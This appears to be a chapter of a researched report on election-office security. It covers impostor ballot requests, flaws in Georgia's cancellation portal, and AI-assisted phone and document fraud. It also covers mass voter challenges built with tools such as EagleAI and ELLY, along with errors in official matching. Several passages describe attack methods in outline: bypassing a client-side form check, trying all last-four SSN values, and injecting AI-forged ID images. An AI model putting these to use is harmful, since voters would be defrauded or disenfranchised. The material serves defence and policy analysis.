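In July 2022 Harry Wait, who leads a Wisconsin group that makes false claims about election fraud, used MyVote, the state's voter website, to request the ballots of Robin Vos, the Republican speaker of the state Assembly, and Cory Mason, the Democratic mayor of Racine. Wait entered their personal information, including birth dates, according to WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, and asked for the ballots to go to his own home. TMJ4, a Milwaukee television station, reported that Mason's ballot arrived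 and Wait never opened it. He said he had wanted to expose weaknesses in the system. His lawyer said Wait had emailed Vos, Mason, the district attorney and the sheriff about six hours after making the requests.

The courts did not accept Wait's motive as a defence. In March 2026 a jury convicted him of two misdemeanour counts of election fraud and one felony count of identity theft, and acquitted him of a second identity theft count, according to Wisconsin Watch (2026). FOX6's *Wisconsin absentee ballot fraud* reports that a judge sentenced him to three years' probation on 2 June. He was easy to prosecute because he had announced what he had done. The system had let the requests through, and there is no sign that a routine check would have caught them.

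In August 2022 the Wisconsin Elections Commission added a check against false ballot requests. It mailed cards to the registered addresses of the 3,962 voters whose ballots for the coming primary were due to go elsewhere, telling them to call if they had not made the request. Staff also looked for multiple requests from the same device and referred suspicious ones to local clerks, who could cancel them.

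The cards brought no further reports of fraud and cost $587, or about 15 cents each, according to WPR's *WEC will continue mailings aimed at catching fraudulent absentee ballot requests*. Commissioner Mark Thomsen, a Democratic appointee, called more mailings "overkill" when Wait's was the only known case. Bob Spindell, a Republican appointee, thought the cards would deter impostors. The commission voted unanimously to continue the mailings.

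None of the 3,962 people reported a false request, which is fairly good evidence that such requests were rare. If every victim would have called, a true rate above about one in 1,300 would probably have produced at least one report. Some victims would have missed or ignored the card, so the rate could have been higher than that. Spindell's argument is the better one for the future, because the cards cost little and are useful no matter how the impostor got the voter's details or how many requests a program can file.

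The main weakness of the cards is timing. Before the November 2022 election, the commission mailed 12,739 cards in a first batch and scheduled a second for 3 November, five days before the vote. A voter who got a card that Saturday had one working day to act. Email or text alerts are faster, but they help only if they go to contact details that were on file before the request. Voters can also follow their ballots on MyVote, which shows postal tracking data according to Wisconsin Elections Commission (2025) training for clerks, but someone who never asked for a ballot has no reason to check it.

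Notices also don't work when the voter is invented. In October 2022 Kimberly Zapata, deputy director of Milwaukee's election commission, used MyVote to request three military ballots in made-up names. Wisconsin does not require military voters to register, so clerks had no earlier address to write to. Clerks in three municipalities mailed the ballots to a state legislator's home, according to WPR's description of the complaint. A jury convicted Zapata, and a judge sentenced her to a year's probation and a $3,000 fine, according to ABC News' *A former Milwaukee election official is fined $3,000*. For requests like these, the office needs evidence that the person exists and qualifies, such as a match with military records.

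### Signatures on returned ballots

In many states, election staff compare the signature on a ballot envelope with the one on file. If the two seem to differ, a second person usually looks at them, and the voter can often then confirm or correct the signature. Wisconsin relies on a witness instead. Signature comparison happens after the ballot is requested, so it can catch an impostor who returns a stolen ballot, but it doesn't help a voter whose ballot never arrived.

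Software makes signatures easier to forge. An image tool can extract a signature from a scanned petition or property deed, and a printer or pen plotter can put it on an envelope. The forger still needs a sample for every voter, along with the voter's ballot and envelope, so comparing signatures offers some protection against mass fraud. But staff should not treat a good match as proof of identity. Stricter comparison would mostly hurt genuine voters, because signatures change with age, illness and haste, and the one on file may be a scrawl on a motor vehicle agency's touchpad.

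Officials also have to protect the signature on file. Where a state lets people upload a signature image when they update their registration, an impostor could replace the real signature, and the signature on a forged ballot would then match. Officials can prevent this by keeping the older signatures, comparing against all of them, and writing to the voter whenever a new one arrives.

### Georgia's cancellation portal

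An impostor who cancels a voter's registration gains nothing except the voter's exclusion. Georgia opened a website for cancellations on 29 July 2024. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Simplifies Cancelling Voter Registrations and Increasing Voter Roll Accuracy* (2024) presented it as a convenience for people moving out of state. A user entered a name, birth date and county to begin, then the last four digits of a Social Security number or a full licence number to finish. People without either number could print a form.

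Three faults came to light within about a week:

- The site briefly displayed the very numbers needed to complete a cancellation to anyone who supplied a name, birth date and county. The state blamed a software update and said it had fixed the error within an hour, according to ABC News' *Georgia website that lets people cancel voter registrations briefly displayed personal data*.
- The Current (2024), a Georgia news site, found similar data in the computer code that the portal sent to some users' browsers.
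- Jason Parker, a cybersecurity researcher, found that a user could delete a few lines of the page's code in an ordinary browser and submit a request with no licence number. Finding the flaw took Parker less than two hours, and using it took about a minute, according to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation.

The last of these was a kind of design error that long predates AI. The page checked for the number on the user's computer, where the user could bypass the check. The state's server should have refused any request without the number. The state changed the site after journalists reported the flaw, and said it would not have accepted incomplete applications anyway.

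Several people tried to use the portal to cancel the registrations of the secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, whose birthdays a social media user had posted. ProPublica reported that the state was monitoring requests and spotted the attempts. A spokesman listed other protections for less famous voters: the site limited repeated submissions by one user, a county worker decided on each request, and the voter was sent a postcard saying that the registration would end unless they responded. A voter who missed the card could cast a provisional ballot, which would count once they swore that they had not meant to cancel.

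The county worker's review stops a request with missing or wrong details. It offers little protection when the impostor has the correct details, because the worker sees a complete form that matches the record. The voter's protection then comes from the postcard and the provisional ballot, neither of which depends on secret information. Georgia's provisional rule is stronger than the one Riverside voters faced in 2016, since it lets a sworn statement reverse the false change.

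The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2024) objected that the portal did not collect a new address for sending a notice. The objection matters most for people who really have moved, because the postcard goes to their registered address, where somebody else may now live. The spokesman also fairly pointed out that the old methods, which sent the same sensitive numbers by unencrypted email or post, were less secure. The security expert Schneier (2024), in *Problems with Georgia's Voter Registration Portal*, acknowledged that it is difficult to make a site easy for unskilled users and hard for fraudsters.

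Voter challenges are a separate legal process from the portal, and challengers act in their own names.

### Voters on the phone

Many calls to an election office, such as questions about opening hours, need no proof of identity. Impersonation becomes a risk when a caller asks staff to change or send something. A clerk will typically ask for a name, birth date and address, all of which an impostor can find. The caller's voice adds no proof, because staff have rarely heard the voter before.

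AI makes phone requests easier to exploit. A program can now hold a live conversation, sound like a worried 80-year-old, answer a clerk's unexpected questions, and make many calls at once. Staff can limit the harm by letting callers start a transaction but not redirect it. Florida, for example, lets voters ask for a mail ballot by phone but generally requires a written request to send it to an address not on file. An impostor on the phone can then do little more than have a ballot sent to an address already on file for the voter. Staff should also never read details from the record aloud for the caller to confirm, because an impostor could use them in the next call.

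A caller who gets nothing from the clerk can still do damage by tying up the line. CISA foresaw this being done with scripted calls in cloned voices. No public case seems to have emerged, though an office flooded with convincing callers might not realise that the voices were synthetic.

Real callers alone can overwhelm an election office's phone lines. In October 2024 a false claim spread online that Oregon's voter pamphlet left out Donald Trump. The pamphlet listed him as a candidate but had no statement from him because he had not submitted one. So many people from outside the state called that the elections division shut down its phone lines on a Thursday, according to ABC News' *Callers responding to a false election claim overwhelm Oregon officials*. Its email system was overwhelmed too. On Friday staff began screening voicemails, first calling back Oregonians who had specific, answerable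 questions, and they expected to reopen fully by Monday.

A small staff has very little spare capacity. Two people who spend four minutes on each call can take 30 calls an hour, so a program that places one call a minute would take up all their time and leave another 30 calls an hour waiting. Detecting synthetic voices would not solve this, because detectors are unreliable here for the same reasons as on calls from officials. Oregon's method of sending callers to voicemail works better. It frees the line immediately, and staff can choose whom to call back based on the question and on whether the number and name belong to a local voter. However, a voter who needs an answer before the polls close may wait too long.

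In exercises that the Bipartisan Policy Center ran in five states in 2024, participants considered floods of fake forms and complaints. *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration* (Jackson, Weil and Adler, 2024) recommends making submission slightly harder, sorting real complaints from fakes and duplicates, and preparing standard replies. Duplicates are harder to find when AI varies the wording, but officials can still sort requests by what the person needs and which voter record is involved. Poll workers also need an unpublished number for reaching the election office, and counties need one for reaching the state, so that a flood of voter calls on election day does not cut them off.

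### Forged documents and faked video

Some offices might respond by asking voters to upload a photograph of their licence or appear on video, but those checks would rely on the kind of evidence that AI forges best. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that sets technical standards, addresses this problem in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). It wrote them for services that verify people's identities online, and they do not bind local election offices.

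NIST describes attackers who use generative AI to make an image or video of a licence or a face, then feed it directly into the checking system in place of the live camera picture (an injection attack). A clerk on a video call would see what looked like a voter holding up a licence. NIST concludes that all remote identity checks are vulnerable in some way, whether software or a trained person examines the picture.

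NIST's guidelines require services to look for signs of a fake camera, analyse the images for tampering, and give people on video calls unpredictable instructions, such as moving an object between the camera and their face. But NIST acknowledges that live capture and checks for a real person do not stop every such attack. A county election office with two staff could not run these defences itself and would have to buy them.

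The guidelines also forbid services to verify people by what they know, as most election websites do, and state that knowing a Social Security number is not evidence of identity. They accept a code sent to an address or phone number that the service has independently validated. The code must have at least six random digits and, when mailed within the contiguous United States, must expire within 21 days. An impostor with a stolen birth date would still need access to the voter's mailbox to use a mailed code.

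AI does not help anyone open a mailbox, and it cannot deduce a random licence number from a voter's name. But the last four digits of a Social Security number have only 10,000 possible values, so an ordinary program could try them all against one voter's record if the site allowed it. The site should therefore limit attempts on each record, not just from each device, and avoid telling a failed applicant which detail was wrong. NIST requires the second precaution to stop attackers from correcting stolen data.

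### How many genuine voters would stronger proof turn away?

Each added check also blocks some eligible people. NIST allows automated document checks to reject up to one genuine document in ten and to accept up to one forgery in ten. Suppose 10,000 requests for mail ballots arrive online and ten are false. Software performing at those limits would stop nine false requests and refuse about 1,000 real voters. Good products may do much better than these limits, but genuine voters so outnumber impostors that software with a 1% error rate would still refuse about 100 of them.

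Texas adopted a milder requirement in a 2021 law, which made voters write a licence number or partial Social Security number on their mail ballot paperwork. The number had to match one in their registration record. In the March 2022 primary, counties rejected about 12% of returned mail ballots, compared with roughly 1% in the 2020 general election, according to state figures. Many voters had missed the new box on the envelope or written a number the state did not have on file. By November 2022, after the instructions and design improved, the rate had fallen to about 3%. Much of the harm, but not all, therefore came from the form and could be reduced.

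Accounts with passwords are costly as well. After the 2012 attack, Miami-Dade estimated that giving every online requester a username and password would cost about $843,000 at first and perhaps $743,000 for each later major election, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2014). The accounts would also have made requests harder for voters. The county instead had its vendor make it easier for staff to review online requests, at no extra cost.

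Some critics would go further and give up the websites. The Heritage Foundation's *Iranian Hackers Indictment Shows Vulnerability of Online Voter Registration* argued for this, citing charges against two Iranians over interference in the 2020 election. The websites do make it easier to submit large numbers of false requests. But paper requests often rely on the same personal details, and staff cannot easily see that a hundred envelopes came from one sender. Online registration also saves clerks typing. In Arizona, processing cost 3 cents for each online registration and 83 cents for each paper one, according to figures that Sweeney and her co-authors cite.

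Election offices can keep their online request sites and apply stronger checks to the few requests that could do the most harm. A ballot going to the voter's registered address needs little more than the usual details. If a ballot is going elsewhere, or the request closely follows a change of address, staff should review the request and immediately send a notice to the earlier address. In Wisconsin's August 2022 primary, fewer than 4,000 requests were for ballots to be sent somewhere other than the voter's registered address. If there is time, the office can hold the ballot until the voter enters a code sent by mail, but a student or patient away from home may never see the letter, so staff need another way to confirm their requests.

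NIST recommends trained staff, whom it calls trusted referees, for people who can't pass the standard checks, including people with disabilities, people without a home, and victims of identity theft. A county clerk can do the same job by calling a number already in the record or accepting a different document in person. Close to an election, when letters are too slow, the safer default is to send the ballot and mark the record so that the ballot is reviewed when it comes back. The office can still examine a suspicious ballot before counting it, but it can't let a voter who missed the election vote later.

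## Mass voter challenges prepared with software

Most states let private citizens use their own names to challenge other voters' registrations, and the election office has to respond. Identity checks do little against mass challenges because challengers don't have to pose as anyone, unlike someone who cancels a stranger's registration through a state website. The office has to judge the evidence against each voter, and software can now produce challenges much faster than staff can judge them.

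### From filing to decision

In March 2022 Frank Schneider, a former chief financial officer, emailed the election director of Forsyth County, a wealthy suburb north of Atlanta, Georgia. He attached a spreadsheet of 13 people who had allegedly registered at post office boxes, and asked for a hearing on whether they could vote. Georgians normally have to register where they live. ProPublica reported on the case.

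Georgia has two procedures for challenging voters, which officials call by their section numbers in the state code. A "229" challenge asks the county election board to take a voter off the roll. The board notifies the voter and holds a hearing within about a month, where the challenger has to prove the case. A "230" challenge asks the board to question someone's right to vote in a coming election, and the board must consider it immediately. If the board finds probable cause, it marks the voter as "challenged", and the voter may have to cast a provisional ballot.

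The Forsyth board heard 11 of Schneider's 13 cases that June, upheld five and dismissed six. Two engineers who travelled all year for work kept their registrations after returning a form that explained why they used a post office box. Joseph Riggs, who was living in a tent, got a letter telling him to attend a hearing at 9 a.m. on a working day or send in paperwork. He did not remember seeing the paperwork option, could not easily take unpaid time off, and lost his registration. Barbara Helm, who had also been homeless, missed the letter. She learned of her removal during early voting in October, after the deadline to register again. She cast a provisional ballot, which the board counted.

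Much therefore depended on whether a voter saw the letter and could answer it. In some other places, a single official can decide a challenge. In Waterford, Michigan, over 1,000 people lost their registrations after one person's challenge, though most later got them back, according to the advocacy group Protect Democracy.

### What federal law allows

The National Voter Registration Act (NVRA), which applies in all but six states, limits why and when officials may remove voters from the roll. They can act quickly when a voter dies or asks to leave. A suspected move takes much longer:

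1. The office mails the voter a notice with a reply card.
2. If the voter confirms in writing that they have left the area, the office can cancel the registration.
3. If the voter doesn't reply, the office must wait through two federal general elections. It can cancel the registration only if the person has not voted in that time.

Someone who ignored a notice sent in August 2026 would stay on the roll until after the November 2028 election. The wait gives a wrongly suspected voter two chances to vote.

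The NVRA also requires officials to finish any systematic programme of removals at least 90 days before a federal election. For the 2026 midterms the cut-off was 5 August. After that date, officials may still remove a voter based on evidence about that person. In *Arcia v. Florida Secretary of State* (2014), the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama made this distinction when it ruled against a Florida programme that matched the rolls with a federal immigration database.

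These rules were written for officials and don't fit private challenges well. It is unclear whether a board that grants a thousand challenges from one spreadsheet has made a thousand individual decisions or run one systematic programme. At the June 2022 hearing in Forsyth, the Republican vice chair, Joel Natt, moved to remove Riggs, Helm and another voter together. The board's lawyer warned that this could look systematic, so the board voted on them one at a time. Andrew Garber of the Brennan Center argued that splitting up a list this way is still systematic, and the lawyer disagreed. Natt later called the removals "a mistake".

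Forsyth's board dismissed about 28,500 of Schneider's later challenges because they relied on matching the roll with the Postal Service's change-of-address list, a method a federal court had disallowed as systematic. Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, at first removed about 1,700 challenged voters. It then switched to marking voters as "challenged" and settling their cases after the election. ProPublica concluded that Riggs and Helm would have avoided their difficulties if Forsyth had done the same.

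### EagleAI, IV3 and the people who use them

In the Georgia record, real residents filed challenges in bulk. The most prolific used their own names, and some defended their lists at public hearings. Filing under a false name would be a form of impersonation, which an office could address by confirming the filer's identity. That check would not have stopped Schneider, who filed more than 31,500 challenges in 2022.

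The best-known software for preparing challenges is EagleAI (pronounced "Eagle Eye"), created by Rick Richards, a retired Georgia doctor. He told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that concerned citizens can use it to review registrations against public data and "with a click send the data to their local election officials". According to GPB, Georgia's public broadcaster, he told supporters that the tool was also for the state and for county boards that receive 15,000 challenges on a spreadsheet and don't know what to do with them.

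EagleAI compares the voter roll with sources such as change-of-address records, obituaries, property records and lists of business addresses. It flags registrations that seem inconsistent with those sources, and a volunteer reviews them and picks some to challenge. The software then fills in the forms. The Brennan Center reported that, in one demonstration, the software could also store finished forms and file them on the last permitted day, which leaves officials the least time for review.

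Since 2025 Richards and his son have offered two successors to EagleAI: ELLY, for counties and activists, and Psephos, for states. *ELLY and Psephos* (2026), a critical account by the voting rights group Campaign Legal Center, describes ELLY as a tidier version of EagleAI with the same data problems.

It is unclear how much AI these tools use. EagleAI's makers have advertised "the use of AI" and "multi-tiered algorithms", and a supporter has praised ELLY for using artificial intelligence to clean up voter rolls. But the functions they have demonstrated are looking up names, comparing addresses and filling in forms. Ordinary database software can do all of these, and the harm documented so far does not depend on AI.

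True the Vote, a Texas group that campaigns against what it regards as widespread election fraud, runs a similar web tool called IV3. It compares registrations with change-of-address data and lets volunteers prepare challenges from the results. This does not require AI either. The Brennan Center's *Four New Initiatives Driving Mass Voter Challenges* (2024) covers IV3, EagleAI and two other tools, VoteRef and Check My Vote.

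True the Vote announced challenges to roughly 360,000 voters before the January 2021 Senate runoffs in Georgia. A federal judge later declined to find that the campaign had illegally intimidated voters, but he wrote that its list "utterly lacked reliability" (Swift, Loving and colleagues, 2024, *Unraveling the Rise of Mass Voter Challenges*).

An AI agent can look up the obituary, property record and social media posts of each person flagged in a mass challenge, then write a separate statement with its own wording and attachments. Five thousand such statements would look like individual cases, even if they all relied on the same weak method of matching records. Boards that now dismiss challenges because they arrive as a spreadsheet would have to check how each claim was produced and what evidence supports it.

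### The Georgia record since 2021

Georgia passed a law in 2021 that explicitly allows voters to file unlimited challenges against other voters in their county. ProPublica collected the results up to 2023 from 30 of the state's 159 counties, including the 20 largest. Six people filed about 89,000 of the roughly 100,000 challenges. Boards upheld roughly 11,100. At least 2,350 of those voters were removed from the rolls, and at least 8,700 were given "challenged" or equivalent status.

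Challenges surged again before the 2024 presidential election, but boards upheld far fewer. AP's *Republicans challenge more than 63,000 voters in Georgia, but few removed* covers 45 counties from July to October 2024 and reports that barely 1% of the challenged voters were removed or marked as challenged. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that boards in four large Atlanta-area counties rejected more than 45,000 challenges and agreed to remove fewer than 50 voters.

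The surge followed a new state law, Senate Bill 189, whose rules on challenges took effect in July 2024. Under the law, a board has probable cause to uphold a challenge if the voter has died, has registered or voted elsewhere, has claimed a homestead tax exemption elsewhere, or has an address that government records class as nonresidential. A change-of-address record is not enough by itself. The law also stops boards from hearing new challenges in the last 45 days before an election.

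Some of those grounds are easy to allege from public data. At a 2024 hearing in Bibb County, a challenger named Sumrall presented an EagleAI list of just under 800 voters. The Current reported that it included 48 people registered at post office or shipping boxes, 159 Mercer University students who shared a campus address, and 585 people allegedly registered in two places. "Anybody can make a spreadsheet," one board member said. The board refused every challenge. According to OPB's *A data tool being used to challenge voter registrations* (2024), the board pointed out that all students on campus have the same address and that homeless people and people escaping domestic abuse rely on post office boxes. Most of the people who had supposedly moved had not tried to vote in years.

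Even rejected challenges take up staff time. In 2022 activists associated with the group VoterGA challenged 37,000 registrations in Gwinnett County. The Brennan Center reported that the county spent hundreds of hours on them, which is less than two minutes per challenge on average. A Brennan Center staff member wrote in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, that five to ten experienced workers did nothing else, six days a week, and that the challenge led to no removals. Other counties also paid for extra hearings, thousands of letters, lawyers and technical consultants.

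The Brennan Center counted at least 185,232 private challenges in 2024 after requesting records in nine states, according to Colorado Newsline's *Brennan Center report predicts mass voter challenges likely in midterm elections* (2026). Officials had clearly accepted 5,477 of them, or about 3%. Georgia accounted for nearly half of the challenges counted. The true total is probably higher, because many offices don't track challenges or did not reply in full.

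By 2026 state officials in Georgia were using the challengers' software. Groves (2026) reported in *Georgia election board promotes new voter-roll tool ahead of midterms* that an investigator for the State Election Board sent Chatham County about 220 registrations that ELLY had flagged, with the instruction "PLEASE INVESTIGATE ALL". Another of the board's investigators, Jason Frazier, had earlier filed almost 10,000 challenges in Fulton County and helped develop EagleAI.

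Anne Dover, the elections director in Cherokee County, tested ELLY against official records. It wrongly flagged her husband as possibly having voted twice and a county board member's living wife as possibly dead. Dover also checked 50 voters whom it listed at nonresidential addresses and reported that the list was wrong. ELLY had classed apartments as commercial property and some homes as nightclubs.

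A week after the November 2026 midterms, Max Clavijo, a Republican member of the Forsyth election board, challenged dozens of ballots using information from ELLY. He suggested that dead people had cast four of them. In *A Tool Built by Election Deniers Said These Voters Were Dead*, Clark, Blau and Harris (2026) found that all four voters were alive, including a 24-year-old woman. The board rejected the challenge.

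### Why most flags are wrong

Matching can be fairly accurate for each voter and still produce a list that is mostly wrong. In an invented example, a county has 100,000 registered voters, of whom 500 are ineligible. The software flags 90% of the ineligible voters and 2% of the eligible ones.

- It correctly flags 450 of the 500 ineligible voters.
- It wrongly flags 1,990 of the 99,500 eligible voters.
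- The list therefore has 2,440 names, and only 450 of them, or 18%, belong on it.

If staff take 15 minutes to review each name, the list requires 610 hours of work, or about three full weeks for each of five people. The next table shows how the result changes if the software improves in either of two ways.

| Version of the software | Names flagged | Share correctly flagged | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
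| Original | 2,440 | 18% | 610 |
| Finds all 500 ineligible voters | 2,490 | 20% | 623 |
| Wrongly flags 0.2% of eligible voters instead of 2% | 649 | 69% | 162 |

Finding more of the ineligible voters makes almost no difference, because there are so few of them. Reducing false matches helps much more, but the challengers' data make this difficult. Groves reported that ELLY lacks driver's licence numbers, Social Security numbers and full birth dates. Two women named Maria Garcia, both born in 1980, can look like one person registered twice. Full birth dates would reduce the chance of confusing them to about one in 365.

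Accurate data can also lead to mistaken challenges. A voter can have a mailing address in another state and still live in Georgia. Sara Ketchum moved temporarily to Washington, D.C., for work and came home in time to vote, but she was challenged because of her Washington address. When Campaign Legal Center objected to a proposed Georgia rule in June 2026, it raised the problems of temporary absence and confusion between people with similar names. A better AI model could recognise more misspelled names, but it could not determine from an address whether somebody intends to return.

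### Official matching goes wrong too

Election offices have better data than private challengers, but their lists also contain errors. A prominent recent example is SAVE, a federal system for checking immigration and citizenship status, which the Trump administration expanded so that states could check their voter rolls in bulk. The expanded system uses Social Security records, which can still list people as noncitizens after they naturalise.

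In Maricopa County, Arizona, the Republican recorder, Justin Heap, used SAVE to identify 60 supposed noncitizens who had voted. The county's chief prosecutor, Rachel Mitchell, investigated them, and 52 turned out to be citizens, as Hupka (2026) reported in *52 out of 60 voters flagged as noncitizens in key Arizona county*. This is a small group, so the result is not an error rate for SAVE as a whole. The check had some value because it correctly flagged the other eight voters (13%), but a list with this many errors justifies only an investigation, not canceling registrations.

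Correcting a false flag can take longer than making one. On 21 October, less than two weeks before the election, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued because Heap's office had not restored 25 voters whom SAVE had wrongly flagged (Hupka, 2026, *These Arizona voters were falsely flagged as noncitizens*). The two sides went to court-ordered mediation, and Raw Story's *'Lying to YOU': Arizona Republican torches GOP official over citizen voter purge* (2026) reported on 24 October that the state had dropped the case. The county agreed to restore the registrations (Saksa, 2026, *Maricopa County will restore citizens' voting registrations, Arizona AG says*).

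By June 2026, officials had run the details of tens of millions of voters through the expanded SAVE system, according to *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (Joffe-Block, 2026). If SAVE wrongly flagged one citizen in 10,000, a check of 30 million voters would put 3,000 citizens under suspicion. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled the expansion unlawful and blocked it on privacy grounds. *Federal SAVE database in limbo, disrupting Arizona voter citizenship checks* (O'Shaughnessy, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Florida then ordered the government to restore access for four Republican-led states. As a result, the system was available in only some states in July.

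Errors also occur without a federal database. In Antrim County, Michigan, Republican clerk Victoria Bishop took steps to remove more than 1,600 of 21,000 voters, sometimes on inaccurate grounds. One of them was Barb Mullaly, a village council member who had not moved or stopped voting. The state's elections bureau found that Bishop had not followed state law, according to Votebeat's *Rogue election denier clerk caught trying to purge voters* (2026).

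*A Systematic Review of the 109,119 Voter Registration Drops in Ohio* examined registrations that disappeared during the federal 90-day period. Public sources could explain 87% of them, mostly as deaths, duplicates or changes voters made themselves. The other 14,539 had no lawful explanation in those sources. Some of these may have had a lawful reason recorded only in county files, so outsiders cannot tell how many were improper.

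### The case for private challenges

Challengers argue that inaccurate rolls are a problem and that officials are slow to fix them. ABC News' *In Georgia, conservatives seek to have voters removed from rolls* reports their view that Georgia's clean-up is badly inadequate and that errors invite fraud. The federal process for removing a voter who has moved does take years, and in the meantime an election office may mail a ballot to the old address. In 2025 Georgia cancelled about 478,000 inactive registrations, about 6% of its roll, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

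They also see the work as a public service. Frazier called himself "free labor trying to help the system" and said he wanted mail ballots to go to the right addresses. Schneider pointed out that a challenge has no effect unless the board approves it. Richards says that ELLY shows discrepancies, which are not allegations of fraud, and that officials decide what to do about them. A neighbour or relative can know about a death or a move before it appears in any database.

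Richards also complains that boards never seriously considered the challenges: "They just denied it." He has a point, because the low success rate does not directly measure how accurate the challenges were. Forsyth dismissed 28,500 challenges because of the method used to prepare them, without finding that each voter was eligible, and some of those people had probably moved. ProPublica found that challenges sometimes identified real errors and occasionally led to a correction sooner than routine maintenance would have.

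But most of those corrections would have happened anyway. In 2023 Georgia contacted about 875,000 voters who had moved or had not voted for several years, more than a hundred times as many as private citizens successfully challenged the next year. An outdated registration also does not mean that anyone voted fraudulently, and officials in several Georgia counties told ProPublica that they knew of no challenge that had led to a successful fraud prosecution. Few challenges concern citizenship, despite much public concern about it. Protect Democracy's *Analyzing mass voter challenges in 2024* covers about 35,000 challenged records in six states, of which 34 concerned citizenship.

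Much of the burden of these challenges falls on eligible voters. Chris Ramsey, a cancer patient with a weakened immune system, drove to a crowded hearing in Fulton County to defend his registration after Frazier challenged it because of a clerical error in his address. Somebody also challenged Frazier's own registration, claiming his home was a business address because he sold vegetables there. He called the challenge frivolous and retaliatory, and the board did not approve it.

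Challenges also have a history that makes some voters see them as intimidation. In 1946 Eugene Talmadge, a candidate for governor of Georgia, gave supporters challenge forms and urged them to strike most Black voters from the rolls. ProPublica found that 78% of the voters Frazier challenged who had voted in a recent primary had chosen the Democratic one, compared with 67% of primary voters across the county. The gap may be due more to where he looked than to his intentions, but it adds to the suspicion.

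Mass challenges are harder to justify than individual ones. A relative who reports a death may tell the election office something it doesn't know, but someone who matches the whole roll against a postal list repeats a check that the office can do better with its own data, and adds false matches for staff to sort out.

### Which safeguards work against bulk challenges

A rule requiring firsthand knowledge would exclude nearly all bulk challenges, because nobody has firsthand knowledge of 30,000 voters. Some states and counties have refused EagleAI filings on this ground, according to Campaign Legal Center. AI does not weaken the rule much. A program can write a convincing account of a visit to an empty house, but the challenger would still have to lie about having gone there. The rule can also exclude good evidence, such as a stranger's death certificate. A fairer version would accept either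 personal knowledge or an official record that clearly identifies the voter.

Requiring sworn statements has done little to limit the number of challenges. VoterGA activists brought tens of thousands of affidavits to Gwinnett's election office, and software can now fill in the same form for every voter on a list. An oath is more useful if challengers have to swear to what they personally checked about each voter and answer questions at the hearing. The office should also use contact details already on file to confirm that the challenger is a real voter in the county. Otherwise, somebody could use invented or stolen names to get around any limit on filings.

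The evidence standard matters most, since weak evidence causes most of the errors. Under one Georgia county's written policy, a list match is not enough to remove a voter, and a typo in an address is not a reason to remove one. The Brennan Center recommends that all other counties adopt this policy. Georgia's 2024 law moves partly in this direction by treating change-of-address data as insufficient evidence. But the law also accepts a nonresidential address as a ground for a challenge, which invites errors because tax and zoning categories are poor evidence of where people live.

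Fulton County encountered this problem in October 2026. The ACLU of Georgia (2026), a civil liberties group, reviewed 7,642 voters the county had classed as challenged, over 7,000 of them for supposedly nonresidential addresses. It checked a random sample of 1,100 addresses and found that hundreds were houses, apartments or mixed-use buildings. The county replied that every eligible voter would still be able to vote.

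Forged documents are another reason for a strict standard. Websites already publish fake AI-written obituaries to attract clicks, and a challenger could cite one in good faith. Staff should therefore get a death record from the state agency that issues it instead of relying on a copy attached to the challenge.

Deadlines give staff time but do not reduce the work. Georgia's 45-day limit keeps new hearings out of the busiest weeks, but challengers can file just before it starts. Extending it to match the federal 90 days would leave more time to notify voters and correct mistakes before registration closes. No deadline for challenging registrations would have prevented the Forsyth case of November 2026, because it concerned ballots that people had already cast. According to American Oversight's *Watchdog Sues DOJ for Records*, the founder of ELLY was promoting the tracking of early and absentee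 ballots before the midterms, so offices should prepare for more such cases. They need a quick way to check a supposed death against state records before they certify the result.

A cap on the number of challenges per person would have had the largest effect in Georgia. With a limit of 100 a year, the six most prolific challengers could have filed at most 600 a year between them, unless they recruited others. Georgia's legislature would have to change the law to allow a cap. Someone with 150 well-documented cases should still be able to report them all, so election offices could accept those above the limit as tips and check them during routine voter roll maintenance. Some states fine people for frivolous challenges, but fines are harder to apply fairly because a volunteer who trusts faulty software may sincerely believe its list is accurate.

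Human review protects voters only if the reviewer has independent information. A board that used EagleAI to judge challenges prepared with EagleAI would repeat the same errors. Columbia County, Georgia, nearly adopted the tool in 2023, but the contract never took effect. Staff should start with the office's own records. Ordinary software can compare each challenge with the full birth date and licence number on file and reject those that clearly concern a different person. In the illustration above, removing nine in ten of the false flags this way would cut the review from 610 hours to 162. Staff could then focus on the remaining cases, and should write to a voter only when that voter has something to answer. The letter should explain how to reply by post or phone, so that nobody has to miss work to stay registered.

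These safeguards apply to formal challenges, and activists have found a way around them. Richards has advised supporters to bring sympathetic officials coffee, doughnuts and about 50 names at a time. He said in March 2026 that with this approach "we won't have to submit challenges anymore to the friendlies". Such private lists can contain useful leads, which officials are free to look into, but a voter on one gets no hearing and may never learn who questioned their eligibility. Offices should log every list they receive, publish who sent it, and apply the same evidence standard and federal notice rules as for a formal challenge.

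## Automated public records requests

People who challenge voter registrations in bulk work from the voter roll, which election offices release to them. Almost anyone can also request many other documents, such as emails, contracts and logs of who handled the ballots. Offices have less room to resist these requests than challenges to a voter's registration, because requesters, unlike challengers, usually don't have to prove anything.

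California offices can ask little of people who request public records. The state's Public Records Act gives any "person", including companies and associations, the right to request records, and an agency has ten days to decide whether it holds records it must release, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI. The act does not specify how to make a request, according to Ballotpedia's *California FOIA procedures*, so an email is as valid as a web form. The California Secretary of State's online form requires an email address but not a name.

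Software can now work out what to ask for and write it up, which removes the effort that used to keep the numbers down.

### The surge after 2020

North Carolina's state election office received 330 records requests in 2022 and 179 more in the first part of 2023, which would normally have been a quiet year, according to Just Security's *America's Election Officials Fight Disinformation and Death Threats Ahead of 2024*. Clerks in Oregon described a steeper rise in the Elections & Voting Information Center's *The Impact of Public Records Requests on Local Election Officials*. One remembered two or three requests in a whole election cycle, and said "now we get two or three a day". The report also found that requests used to come mainly from the press and from groups that knew the state's procedures, but many now come from activists who pick up ideas through social media. Some asked for details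 of polling places and poll workers, which Oregon does not have because it votes by mail.

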